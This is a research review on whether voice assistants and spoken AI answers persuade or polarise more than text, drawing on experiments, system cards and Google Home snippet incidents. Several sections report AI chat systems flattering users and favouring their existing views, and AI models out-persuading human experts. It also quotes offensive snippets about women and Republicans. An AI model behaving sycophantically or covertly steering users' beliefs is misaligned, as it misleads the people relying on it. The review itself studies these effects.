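Participants answered the feminism question a second time straight after the conversation and never again. The best clue to how long the shift might last comes from written conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of political conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of spoken conversations faded at the same rate, the shift of −0.96 would fall to between −0.35 and −0.40. Even a lasting change of opinion might not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match.

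Frantzi and colleagues worry that the effects of daily conversations could add up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to spoken or written ChatGPT, but it measured loneliness and dependence, not opinions. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). If people in the feminism experiment were equally new to it, some of the effect could come from novelty and wear off with practice.

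Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 are missing from the final sample, and the "too far" group ended up the smallest. If people quit because they disliked arguing with that model, those who stayed may have been easier to persuade. But the imbalance between groups could be chance (p = 0.064), and about four in five of those who left had never begun a conversation, which suggests technical trouble more than annoyance.

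The experiment also had no group that typed to GPT-4o and read its replies. It shows that a spoken conversation can change opinions on a familiar subject, but reading the same words might have changed them just as much.

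## Does hearing an argument persuade more than reading it?

To isolate the effect of a voice, researchers need to compare people who hear a message with people who read the same words. Psychologists made such comparisons long before voice assistants existed. In 1976 Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly published one of the best known, which presented both easy and difficult messages in written, audio and video form. Chaiken's 1975 master's thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, which Eagly supervised, had used the same design.

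### Easy and difficult arguments

Chaiken gave 252 students a law student's defence of a company that had withheld a Christmas bonus from its workers. Some students read a transcript, some heard a recording and some watched a video of an actor playing the law student. All had about seven minutes for about 955 words, so readers had time to reread passages.

Half the students received an easy version of three arguments, and half received a difficult version of the same three. In the easy version, a backdated wage increase had cost the company over $9,300. In the difficult version, the backdating was the "retroactivity" of a "wage accretion", and sentences averaged 30 words instead of 20.

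Students then rated on a 15-point scale whether the company should pay. The table shows how much further they leaned towards the company than 47 controls, who had read only the background to the dispute.

| Delivery | Easy message | Difficult message |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 2.94 | 4.73 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |

Writing changed opinions least when the message was easy and most when it was difficult. This reversal was statistically significant (F = 7.89, p < 0.001) and accounts for about 6% of the variation in opinion change. In Chaiken's pairwise tests, audio's lead of 0.81 points over writing on the easy message was not significant, but writing's lead of 2.41 points over audio on the difficult message was. The experiment is therefore better evidence that speech weakens a difficult argument than that it strengthens an easy one.

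Chaiken explained the reversal with a theory that people must first understand an argument and then accept it to be persuaded. Chaiken expected listeners to understand less than readers but accept more of what they understood. An easy message persuades listeners more because both groups understand it about equally well and listeners accept it more readily. With a difficult message, listeners lose track of the argument and cannot go back, so readers understand more and are persuaded more.

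The results support the first step better than the second. Readers recalled an average of 2.37 of the three arguments and listeners recalled 1.98, and comprehension was lowest among people who heard or watched the difficult version. In the audio and video groups, the effect of difficulty disappeared once Chaiken adjusted for how much people remembered and how pleasant they found the experience. Pleasantness mattered at least as much as memory, so a confusing spoken argument may fail to persuade partly because people find it unpleasant.

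But Chaiken found little direct evidence that listeners were more accepting, and readers rated the law student as more expert than listeners did. Comprehension also can't explain why the difficult text changed people's opinions more than the easy one, since readers understood both about equally well.

Most spoken answers are short and simple, so they are closer to Chaiken's easy message. "Zoos save species from extinction" is probably almost as persuasive when heard as when read. An objection that compares survival rates in zoos and in the wild would be harder to follow by ear. If one side of a controversy has simpler arguments, an answer that gives both sides equal time could still favour that side.

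### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o

Before the voice version of GPT-4o became widely available, testers OpenAI had asked to look for weaknesses in it worried that false information might be more persuasive when spoken, especially in an emotional voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, describes a test of how persuasive that voice was.

More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Some heard a recorded clip from GPT-4o or a person, and others had a conversation with one or the other. OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preferences changed. The AI clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human conversations.

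These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that the clips worked better than the conversations. If talking to a person is much more persuasive than hearing a recording, 65% of the effect of talking could be larger than 78% of the effect of a recording.

OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later and estimated the remaining effect at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. Very little was left, but the share that faded is unknown because OpenAI did not publish the immediate shifts in the same units. By contrast, in the research described earlier, written political conversations with GPT-4o kept more than a third of their effect for a month. The effect of speech may fade faster, or party preference may have moved little to begin with, because it is usually more settled than an opinion on a single issue.

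OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text. These ratings don't show that the model persuaded better in writing, because the two tests were too different and neither had one group read what another group heard. The text test covered selected political topics and compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the human writers overall, but it received the medium rating because it beat them in three of twelve comparisons.

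The results are also old. ChatGPT Voice now runs on the models described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), with GPT-Live-1 as the default for paying users and a smaller version for everyone else. AI has also since become more persuasive than people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, in which models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. That advantage may be smaller in speech, because a model can show many facts on a screen in seconds but has to read them aloud at a listener's pace.

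### The same message from an assistant, spoken or written

Frantzi and colleagues describe research comparing the persuasiveness of voice and text agents as sparse. They cite a 2025 experiment by Voorveld and colleagues, in which an agent seemed more human and improved people's attitude to a brand when its intonation followed the structure of the information. This finding is more about how a voice agent should speak than about whether to use voice instead of text.

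Moore and colleagues tested modern AI in 32 typed conversations as well as the 24 spoken ones. The typed conversations were the same length and also moved people further than control conversations did. With groups that small, the researchers could reliably detect only a large difference between speech and text, about three quarters of a standard deviation. People in the spoken conversations also saw a transcript on screen, which removes one of the main differences between the two forms.

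Live conversation also complicates the comparison, because people say different things when they talk than when they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* found that spoken exchanges were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones across 957 student debates with an AI opponent. If speakers changed their minds more than typists, the arguments they made themselves might be the reason.

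Experiments with scripted assistants avoid this problem by keeping the wording the same, but their results conflict. Shwetha Mariadassou, Christopher Bechler and Jonathan Levav found that people were more likely to follow a product recommendation they heard than one they read. The products included brownies, blenders and beer (Reese, 2023, *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*). The effect was small but consistent, and appeared even with an artificial voice.

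In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo report that people found an assistant's recommendation more persuasive as text than aloud. They asked 180 people online to respond to a scenario in which the assistant made the recommendation through a smart speaker, aloud on a phone, or as text on a phone. Those who heard the smart speaker were the most worried about security.

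*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies, with 343 and 594 participants, of voice apps' requests for permission to use personal data. Here too, voice did worse, as people accepted spoken requests less often than written ones. The researchers linked this to the difficulty of processing the requests by ear.

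The stakes may explain some of the disagreement. Following a spoken tip about beer carries almost no risk, while people have reason to be careful when a device asks for personal data. A question about zoos or feminism resembles neither of these situations. The nearest comparison on contested questions is Wang's thesis from Delft, in which podcasts and written summaries changed attitudes by about the same amount.

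### Comparing options by ear

Kurt Munz and Vicki Morwitz study how people use information they hear. Their working paper covers more than 4,000 participants. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz explains the paper's central idea with the example of buying a dictionary. "Brand new" means something on its own, but "20,000 entries" means little until the buyer learns that another dictionary has 10,000. A listener has to remember the first number to compare it with the second.

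In one experiment, participants read or heard whether a multivitamin's ingredients met or missed recommended levels. Readers quickly noticed when the vitamin was better or worse than the benchmark, while listeners gave it ratings closer to the middle. In another, participants reordering snack bars learned that their usual product was unavailable. The substitute had larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to. Listeners were more likely to accept it when told that the new bar had 10 grams more protein than their usual one, because they didn't have to make the comparison themselves.

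*Not-so Easy Listening*, by Munz and Morwitz, reports fifteen experiments on voice shopping. Listeners were worse than readers at telling options apart, chose the recommended item more often, and also put off choosing more often. Munz and Morwitz traced the difficulty to making comparisons and to the load on working memory.

The listeners seem more persuadable when they took the recommended item and less persuadable when they turned down the better snack bar. In both cases they may have struggled to use the details and relied on something simpler, a recommendation in the first and a familiar product in the second.

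The same could happen with a contested question. Someone who has no view on zoos and cannot keep track of the evidence might adopt whatever conclusion the assistant offers. People with firm views might keep them, in which case a one-sided answer would affect undecided people most. But Munz and Morwitz tested purchases, and people may try harder to follow an argument they care about.

### Confidence, speed, pitch and gender

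Chaiken's actor delivered the law student's case both confidently and doubtfully. Students noticed the difference, and in the audio groups the confident version moved opinions further, by about one point on the 15-point scale, but confidence had no significant effect across the experiment as a whole. It is therefore uncertain whether the link between a confident voice and belief, which Ji and colleagues drew from research on single statements, extends to a seven-minute argument.

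Speaking speed has clearer effects on how people judge a speaker. In the research that Leschanowsky and colleagues review, listeners rated faster speakers as more convincing and competent, and faster speech was more persuasive. But speech that is too fast is hard to follow, and in one study people remembered information best at around 180 words a minute. Speaking quickly might therefore make a simple claim more persuasive but a complicated one less so.

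Leschanowsky and colleagues also changed the speed of only the words "Accept" and "Decline" in spoken permission requests, to test whether a company could use the voice to steer the choice. The changes moved people towards accepting, but the researchers could not control the effect as well as they had predicted.

A synthetic voice can stress a word by drawing it out. An assistant could give one argument for zoos and one against, in equally strong words, and still stress the first. This bias is difficult to check because a transcript doesn't show it. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the realism of synthetic voices affected people's decisions, often without their noticing. Reading the two sides in different voices might help listeners keep them apart, but the more natural voice could give its side an advantage.

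One study in the same review found that a higher pitch can make a speaker more credible, contrary to what Goodman and Mayhorn's result suggests.

Findings on the speaker's gender also vary. Chaiken describes a 1967 study by Whittaker and Meade in which people in several countries found a man's recorded message more credible than a woman's. Experiments with automated voices have found that people trust female voices more, but that the voice's gender makes no overall difference to persuasion. Trust ratings evidently do not predict how much a voice will change someone's mind.

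### Why a spoken answer might persuade more

One possible reason is that the effort of listening leaves people less able to criticize what they hear. Chaiken gave students three minutes to write down their thoughts and counted the objections, but found little direct evidence that listeners were less critical.

A later experiment on customer service suggests the opposite. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Is voice really persuasive?*, compared voice and text assistants and considered both mental effort and human-likeness as explanations. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, people found the voice more demanding, which made them think more critically and reduced its persuasive effect.

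Another explanation is that people trust a voice more because it seems human. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley reported in 2017 that people judged someone they disagreed with as more thoughtful and more human after hearing that person's views than after reading them. But people can think better of an opponent without adopting the opponent's opinion, and the voices in that research belonged to real people. Ischen and colleagues concluded that a voice alone may not be enough to make an assistant seem human.

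Trust could still matter when an answer gives no sources. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite Gaiser and Utz, who found that people considered voice messages more credible than text even when the messages had problems with accuracy or attribution.

Mariadassou and colleagues showed some participants a written recommendation in which each word disappeared soon after it appeared. People followed it as often as they followed the spoken one, which makes trust in the voice a less likely explanation for the study's result. The researchers suggest that disappearing information creates an urge to act before it is gone. Reese notes that the messages were short and that participants chose soon after receiving them. Urgency may lead people to buy a beer, but it is less obvious why it would change an opinion about zoos, which requires no immediate action.

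The third explanation, that listeners consider fewer alternatives, has the strongest support. Munz and Morwitz showed that people compare the same options less well when they hear them than when they read them. Ordinary voice search usually also gives people fewer options, and the experiments on search results and on the simulated Alexa found that people's attitudes moved toward the side that supplied more of the arguments they encountered.

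On this account, voice search can affect beliefs even if speech is no more persuasive than text. Someone who reads a one-paragraph AI summary of the case for zoos and then closes the page has encountered the same arguments as someone who heard the summary from a smart speaker.

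## Do one-sided or agreeable answers push people further apart?

One-sided answers can polarise people or shift everyone the same way, depending on who hears which side. The table shows the difference for two groups of equal size that rate zoos on a seven-point scale, assuming that each answer moves its listeners half a point towards the side it presents.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
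|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone hears the case for zoos | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Each group hears its own side | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Each group hears the other side | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |

An opinion poll that reported only the average would show the change when everyone heard the same case, but not the polarisation when each group heard the case for its own side.

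The spoken conversations about feminism even suggest that views can converge. The model that argued feminism had "not gone far enough" moved sceptics and supporters in the same direction, but it moved sceptics much further. Frantzi and colleagues' regression predicts that two people who started 6 points apart, at 8 and 2, would end up 4.5 points apart.

Researchers measure polarisation in at least three ways. They compare the averages of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, calculate the spread of everyone's ratings, or record how far each person moved in the direction they already leaned. These measures can give different results. If half of each group comes to like zoos more and the other half less, the ratings may spread out while the gap between the group averages stays the same.

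### The confirmation loop

A system that favours neither side could still polarise its users if its answers followed the slant of their questions. Someone who doubts renewable energy asks, "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" The system finds pages that match the question and reads out a reason. Because this fits what the person already thought, they accept it without asking for the other side, and their next question assumes the inefficiency. The reverse happens to an enthusiast who asks about the advantages. After a few questions, each has heard only one side, perhaps without intending to.

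Ji and colleagues describe the main parts of this loop as possibilities and did not test them. They add that a system's follow-up options, and how it arranges them, may also reinforce confirmation bias. For example, an assistant that asked the doubter "Do you want to hear about cost or reliability?" would offer two more ways to reach the same conclusion.

This concern predates today's voice products. *The Meant, the Said, and the Understood* (Kiesel, Spina and colleagues, 2021), a five-page conference paper, addressed cognitive biases in conversational argument search, which means looking for reasons for and against a claim by talking with a system. The title can also be read as a list of points where a person's existing view may be reinforced: the question they have in mind, the words they use to ask it, and what they take from the reply.

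The loop needs every link to hold, and nearly all the evidence on the links comes from typed search.

### From belief to question to answer

In *Searching for Affirmation* (2025), Habib, Stoldt and colleagues studied how views on abortion affect Google searches. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024), gives the details. In June 2022, 227 students at one US university rated their views and wrote a search query for each of eight prompts. One prompt asked what they would search for after seeing a post about a doctor who had lost a licence for performing an abortion. Two prompts were about cooking chicken, for comparison. For half the prompts, the students also ran the search and submitted the results page.

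Queries from pro-life and pro-choice students had much the same meaning and style but used different words. The titles, snippets and sources in their results differed at least 16% more between the two camps than between randomly formed groups, while the searches about chicken showed no such difference. Pro-life students got more results from right-wing sources than from left-wing ones, and pro-choice students got more from left-wing sources.

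The researchers then reran the queries on profiles with no search history. The difference shrank but did not disappear, so wording alone affected the results. Habib and colleagues suspect that Google learns from what earlier users with similar wording clicked on, so one partisan's clicks would influence what the next one sees, but they could not examine Google's system to confirm this. Almost all the students were between 18 and 20, and the researchers did not measure whether the results changed anyone's mind.

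*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) describes work by Trielli and Diakopoulos in which members of different ideological groups also worded their political searches differently, but received highly similar results. They called this a "mainstreaming effect". If a voice assistant behaves the same way, opposite leading questions will produce much the same answer, and any slant in that answer will tend to shift both groups' beliefs in the same direction.

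Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined how beliefs shape search terms and how the results then affect beliefs, in 21 studies with 9,906 people. Search terms leaned consistently but weakly toward what people already believed. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy and then wrote a search term. The correlations between their beliefs and the slant of their terms were only 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Just 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so people can ask a leading question while wanting to know the answer.

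The results had a much stronger effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, beliefs on all six topics differed in the direction of the assigned search, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. Another 774 people read a ChatGPT answer to one of the slanted searches, which is closer to voice search because it gives a single composed reply. Their beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

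A study that followed people from search term to belief found a smaller effect, because the terms people choose are seldom as slanted as the ones experimenters assign. In it, 751 people looked up caffeine and health, some with their own search term and others with the assigned term "caffeine health benefits and risks". The published coefficients imply that two people who began one point apart ended about 0.64 points apart after using their own terms, and 0.55 points apart after the broad search. Views therefore converged in both groups, but less when people used their own terms. Some narrowing would appear anyway whenever people give imprecise ratings twice. People may also hold on harder to a view about abortion, since few identify as supporters or opponents of caffeine.

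### A chat system that agrees with the user

*Generative Echo Chamber?*, by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, reports early experiments on whether conversational search strengthens the loop. In the first, 115 Americans looked up universal health care, student debt or federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Forty used a web search page, 38 typed to a chat system built on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chat system with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, which represented the two sides about equally. Participants had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

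The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that fitted their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat and links. People in the chat groups made about three and a half queries each, so a 15-point difference means that every two people together made roughly one more query that fitted their views than went against them.

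Web users could also be selective about which articles they opened, which this measure leaves out. On average, they opened 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed. With chat, some of people's bias may therefore have shifted from what they click to what they ask. Voice search could have the same effect, since a listener has no links to choose from.

Attitudes to the topics hardly changed in any group, and the essays were about equally one-sided. The evidence of polarisation comes from participants' ratings, on five-point scales, of two new articles they read at the end, one for each side. Chat users agreed with the like-minded article 1.79 points more than with the opposing one, or 1.89 points more if they had links, compared with 0.80 for web users (p = 0.002).

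That result is hard to reconcile with the unchanged attitudes. The chat sessions may have made people more dismissive of the other side's arguments without changing their own position. But participants had not rated any articles beforehand, and with about 40 people in each group, the chat group may by chance have included more people who dismiss opposing articles.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the system's opinion. They kept the 75 people who had used the neutral chat systems and added 148 whose system either shared or opposed their view. The total of 223 matches the paper's list of participants, although its introduction gives 213. The opinionated systems retrieved only neutral documents and documents that supported their side, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to favor that side too.

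| Average result | System agreed with user | Neutral system | System disagreed with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive minus opposing queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards existing view, six-point scale | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Supportive minus opposing sentences in essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with like-minded article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The query figures are the best evidence for the last step in the loop, where an agreeable answer leads to another leading question. Participants wrote their first query before the system had told them anything, so most of the extra one-sided questions probably came later, in response to its answers.

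The system may have suggested some of those questions. One participant typed "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer. A voice assistant that ends its answer with "Would you like to hear more?" makes it just as easy to continue in the same direction, because the listener only has to say yes.

The evidence on attitudes is weaker. People whose system agreed with them moved 0.27 points further towards their existing view than people with a neutral system, but this difference was just short of significant (p = 0.053). The neutral group also came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison was not fully random. The researchers did randomly assign people to the agreeing and disagreeing systems, but the difference between those two groups was only 0.19 points and not significant. The two groups did differ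 significantly in how they judged the new articles (p < 0.001).

Participants noticed bias when the system disagreed with them but not when it agreed, rating the agreeing system about as neutral as the neutral one (p = 0.13). Someone caught in the loop may not notice that anything is missing, much like the people who talked about feminism with GPT-4o and thought it supported them.

### Larger experiments with newer models

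Later experiments in text chat give less support to the idea that AI drives people apart. In the most direct test, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after chatting with an AI, or after chatting with a version told to be more sycophantic.

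Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarisation as the difference in average choices between people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. If those inclined to share gave $6 on average and those inclined to keep the money gave $2, polarisation would be $4. Chatting with the ordinary AI reduced this difference by 0.22 standard deviations (p < 0.001).

Chatting with the AI brought people closer together even though it took their side. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. In the more sycophantic version, that gap was 59 points. That version brought people together less, but it still did not push them further apart than no chat (p = 0.34). Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the AI to polarise choices.

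Their explanation is that the AI also told people things they had not considered. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and people also became more confident in their decisions on the other tasks. If they are right, the content of an agreeable answer matters more than its tone, and an answer can both flatter people and give them useful counterarguments.

Deciding how to invest is quite different from deciding whether abortion should be legal, though, because many people start an investment task without a firm view and have every reason to welcome advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, which suggests that the result is not confined to neutral subjects. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models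 made explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, sometimes did.

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each had a typed conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as voting, taxes, energy and the regulation of chatbots, while the rest discussed travel as a control. The researchers did not tell the models which side to take.

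Opinions spread out slightly, but there is no sign that Democrats and Republicans moved apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 on questions about US politics and by 0.10 on questions about chatbots. The increase was significant (p < 0.01), but not significantly larger than the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). Opinions may have spread out a little as people thought about the proposals. The gap between the parties grew by only 0.03 points (p = 0.71).

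Discussion with other people had brought opinions closer together than the conversations with models did. The proposals came from earlier events where Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. At those events, the spread of opinion fell by 0.13 and the gap between the parties by 0.31. The models also supplied information, but each participant talked to one alone, without meeting anyone who held the opposite view, which may be why the conversations left the partisan gap unchanged.

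In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by typing to a chatbot that consistently opposed their arguments, consistently supported them, or gave both sides. Each then discussed the same issue in writing with another person. Those who had used the opposing chatbot were the most likely to change their initial opinion, but they also trusted their chatbot less.

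This seems to conflict with *Generative Echo Chamber?*, where a disagreeing system barely affected attitudes. The difference may come from the tasks. Song's participants had to defend a position, first against a chatbot that answered their arguments and then against a person, while Sharma's were gathering material for an essay and could steer the system with their questions. Song and colleagues' result also needs repeating, because their study averaged fewer than 30 people per chatbot.

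People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner afterwards. Having their views confirmed may therefore leave people's opinions in place without making them more hostile to those who disagree. Researchers who measure only opinions would miss changes in hostility, which matter for whether people with opposing views can still talk to each other.

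### From typing to talking

None of these experiments on the loop used speech. Leading questions are the part most likely to carry over to voice search. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Trippas and colleagues in which people searched by talking through a human intermediary. Their spoken queries were wordier and more varied than typed ones, which leaves more room for people to include an opinion. Sharma's own chat users wrote in a similar way, and one began a query about student loans by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

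Breaking out of the loop takes more effort in speech because the listener has to work from memory. Ji and colleagues note that users must also keep track of the conversation themselves, which gets harder as the conversation grows longer. To check a source, the listener has to ask for its name and then probably find a screen.

But people don't use these safeguards much even when they are easy. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, participants clicked on an average of 0.43 source links per session, and providing links made no difference to their questions or attitudes. Asking again may not help much either. When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to do a second search about caffeine, final beliefs correlated with initial ones at least as strongly (r = 0.73) as after a single search (r = 0.58), though only 130 people took part. Voice search makes follow-ups and source checks harder, but this may matter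 less than it seems, because most readers would have skipped them or repeated the same slant.

Answer length is a more serious difference. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, agreeable AI brought people's views closer together because its replies were long enough to include points the user had overlooked. A two-sentence spoken answer might agree with the user but leave those points out, so their reassuring result applies better to a long conversation with ChatGPT Voice than to a quick reply from a smart speaker.

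Speech could also weaken the loop, because listeners can't skim the parts of an answer they disagree with. Chat users in Sharma's study spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that didn't. A listener has to hear both sides of an answer at the same pace or interrupt.

On this evidence, agreeable spoken answers are more likely to preserve existing disagreements than to widen them. The risk of widening is greatest when the answer is short and closely fitted to a leading question, or when the assistant also adapts its political answers to what it knows about the user. Researchers could test this by recruiting people on both sides of a question and having them ask about it aloud in their own words. Some would hear an answer fitted to their wording, some would hear the same broad answer whatever they asked, and a control group would hear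 an answer about something else. Comparing the gap between the two sides before and after would show whether spoken answers fitted to people's wording push them further apart.

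## Google Home's answers about women, and the evidence on stereotypes

When a leading question expresses a prejudice about a group of people, a voice assistant may answer with a passage that expresses the same prejudice. In December 2016, Google Home, then a new smart speaker, could answer the question "Are women evil?" with a passage that included the sentence "Every woman has a little evil in her".

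According to The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news*, a Guardian writer had noticed the passage at the top of Google's search results. The passage also compared women to prostitutes and claimed that women cannot love men. Danny Sullivan, who founded the trade site Search Engine Land, tweeted on 4 December that Google Home gave the same answer, and Fortune (2018) later reproduced the tweet. Google intervened manually, and the search then returned ordinary links with no highlighted answer.

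More bad answers came to light in March 2017, this time about politics. For BBC's *Google's fake news Snippets*, a reporter asked the speaker, "Is Obama planning a coup?" It replied that Obama might be planning a Communist coup at the end of his term in 2016, which had already passed. On the web, the first link below the same text led to an article debunking the rumour, but the speaker read out only the text. That weekend, Sullivan asked the speaker whether Republicans were fascists, and it answered, "Yes, Republicans equals Nazis" (Fortune, 2017). Google told the BBC that it had changed the coup answer, and apologised for any offence.

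The journalists were testing the device. They did not report how many owners had asked such questions or whether anyone believed the answers.

### How one web page became the whole answer

All these answers were featured snippets, the answer boxes that Google introduced in 2014. Google's software fills the box with a passage from a page that ranks highly for the search. Google Home read the passage aloud and left out the links.

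In a 2018 blog post, Google wrote that it had not weighed the authority of its sources strongly enough for "rare and fringe queries". Few people write pages arguing that women are not evil, so a system that looks for the closest match to the question probably finds mostly pages by people who think women are evil.

Google gave a harmless example of the same problem: people who asked whether reptiles were good pets got a snippet in favour, and people who asked whether they were bad pets got one against. Quartz's *Google is finally admitting it has a filter bubble problem* explains that a page using the words "reptiles", "bad" and "pets" more often would rank higher for the second question. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem*, Sullivan argued that most of the bad answers came from this kind of automatic guess, not deliberate manipulation. The bad answers also favoured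 no single political party. For example, a question about whether Donald Trump was paranoid drew a snippet from a Slate opinion piece that called him mentally ill.

The Slate example also shows the limits of Google's main remedy, choosing more authoritative sources, because a respected publication can still supply a one-sided passage. Search Engine Journal reported that Sarah Presch of the firm Dragon Metrics got contradictory snippets from the same Mayo Clinic article when she searched for a link between coffee and high blood pressure and when she searched for no link.

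Google Home named its source, beginning each snippet with "According to". This helps only listeners who recognise the name. Sullivan suggested that the device call the answer a "best guess". Amazon's Echo avoided more of these errors by relying on databases and vetted sources, but it could answer fewer questions.

Users could report a bad snippet through a link under the box on the web page. Sullivan doubted that enough of them would, because people who ask whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to hear that he is, and those most likely to object rarely ask. The same reasoning applies to "Are women evil?", and people who hear the answer on Google Home have no link to click.

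### Do search results change beliefs about groups?

The closest experiments on whether such answers change beliefs used on-screen pictures and text, and measured which jobs people associate with men and women. None tested hostility towards women.

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The images slightly exaggerated existing gender imbalances. They also showed too few women overall: for a job held equally by men and women, about 45% of the people pictured would be women.

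To measure the effect on beliefs, the researchers asked people what percentage of workers in various jobs were women, hiding this among questions about education, prestige and growth. Two weeks later they showed the same people image results with an altered balance of men and women, and asked again. The image results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate on average. If that figure is the weight people gave the images, a page showing only women would produce an estimate about seven percentage points higher than a page showing only men. People's first estimates had been quite accurate, and they influenced the second estimates far more than the images did.

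Effects were larger for jobs people knew nothing about. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) used four obscure trades, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). They showed 130 Americans image results for each trade, with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers. These proportions matched what Google had returned for the word "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality. Before and after seeing the images, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They then chose between a male and a female applicant.

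| Images shown | Share who thought a woman more likely to do the job | Share who hired the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nine men to one woman | 31% | about 39% |
| Equal numbers | 58% | about 64% |

The hiring figures are calculated from the published test statistics. The gap of 25 percentage points is large, and it arose because the equal images changed participants' existing belief that these workers are men. The mostly male images left that belief roughly where it was (p = 0.32). In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male images did strengthen the male stereotype, but mostly female ones moved beliefs about three times as far the other way. Biased search results may therefore do much of their harm by leaving an existing stereotype uncorrected.

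*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant comparison for spoken answers, which contain no pictures, because its preregistered experiment tested text as well as images. The experiment was completed by 423 Americans. Some searched Google Images for a picture of each of 22 occupations, others searched Google News for a written description of each, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to +1 (male).

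The researchers measured the strength of gender associations by how far ratings fell from zero in either direction. Associations were 0.06 stronger in the image-search group than in both other groups. The text-search group barely differed from the control group (0.001, p = 0.56). The image group also automatically associated men with science and women with the arts more strongly than the control group did, and still did three days later. The researchers considered this last result only suggestive, because scores on that kind of test are less stable.

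The text result offers limited reassurance about voice search because the experiment could rule out only a difference of 0.11 or more between text and control, almost twice the size of the image effect. The written descriptions were also much less gendered than the pictures. A description of a doctor's work need not mention anyone's sex, and a speaker could read it out without reinforcing a stereotype. A sentence claiming that every woman is a little evil is entirely about gender, so a null result for mostly neutral job descriptions is weak evidence about the effect of such a claim.

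Effects were also larger when people knew less about the subject. Beliefs about known occupations shifted by a few points, while beliefs about perukers shifted far more. Similarly, the simulated Alexa had large effects when listeners had never heard of the politicians. The measures differ, so this is only a rough pattern. If it holds, one hostile answer would do little to change most people's opinion of women, because everyone knows women. It could do more harm when the question concerns a small religious or ethnic group whose members the listener has never met, or when the listener already suspects that the answer is yes.

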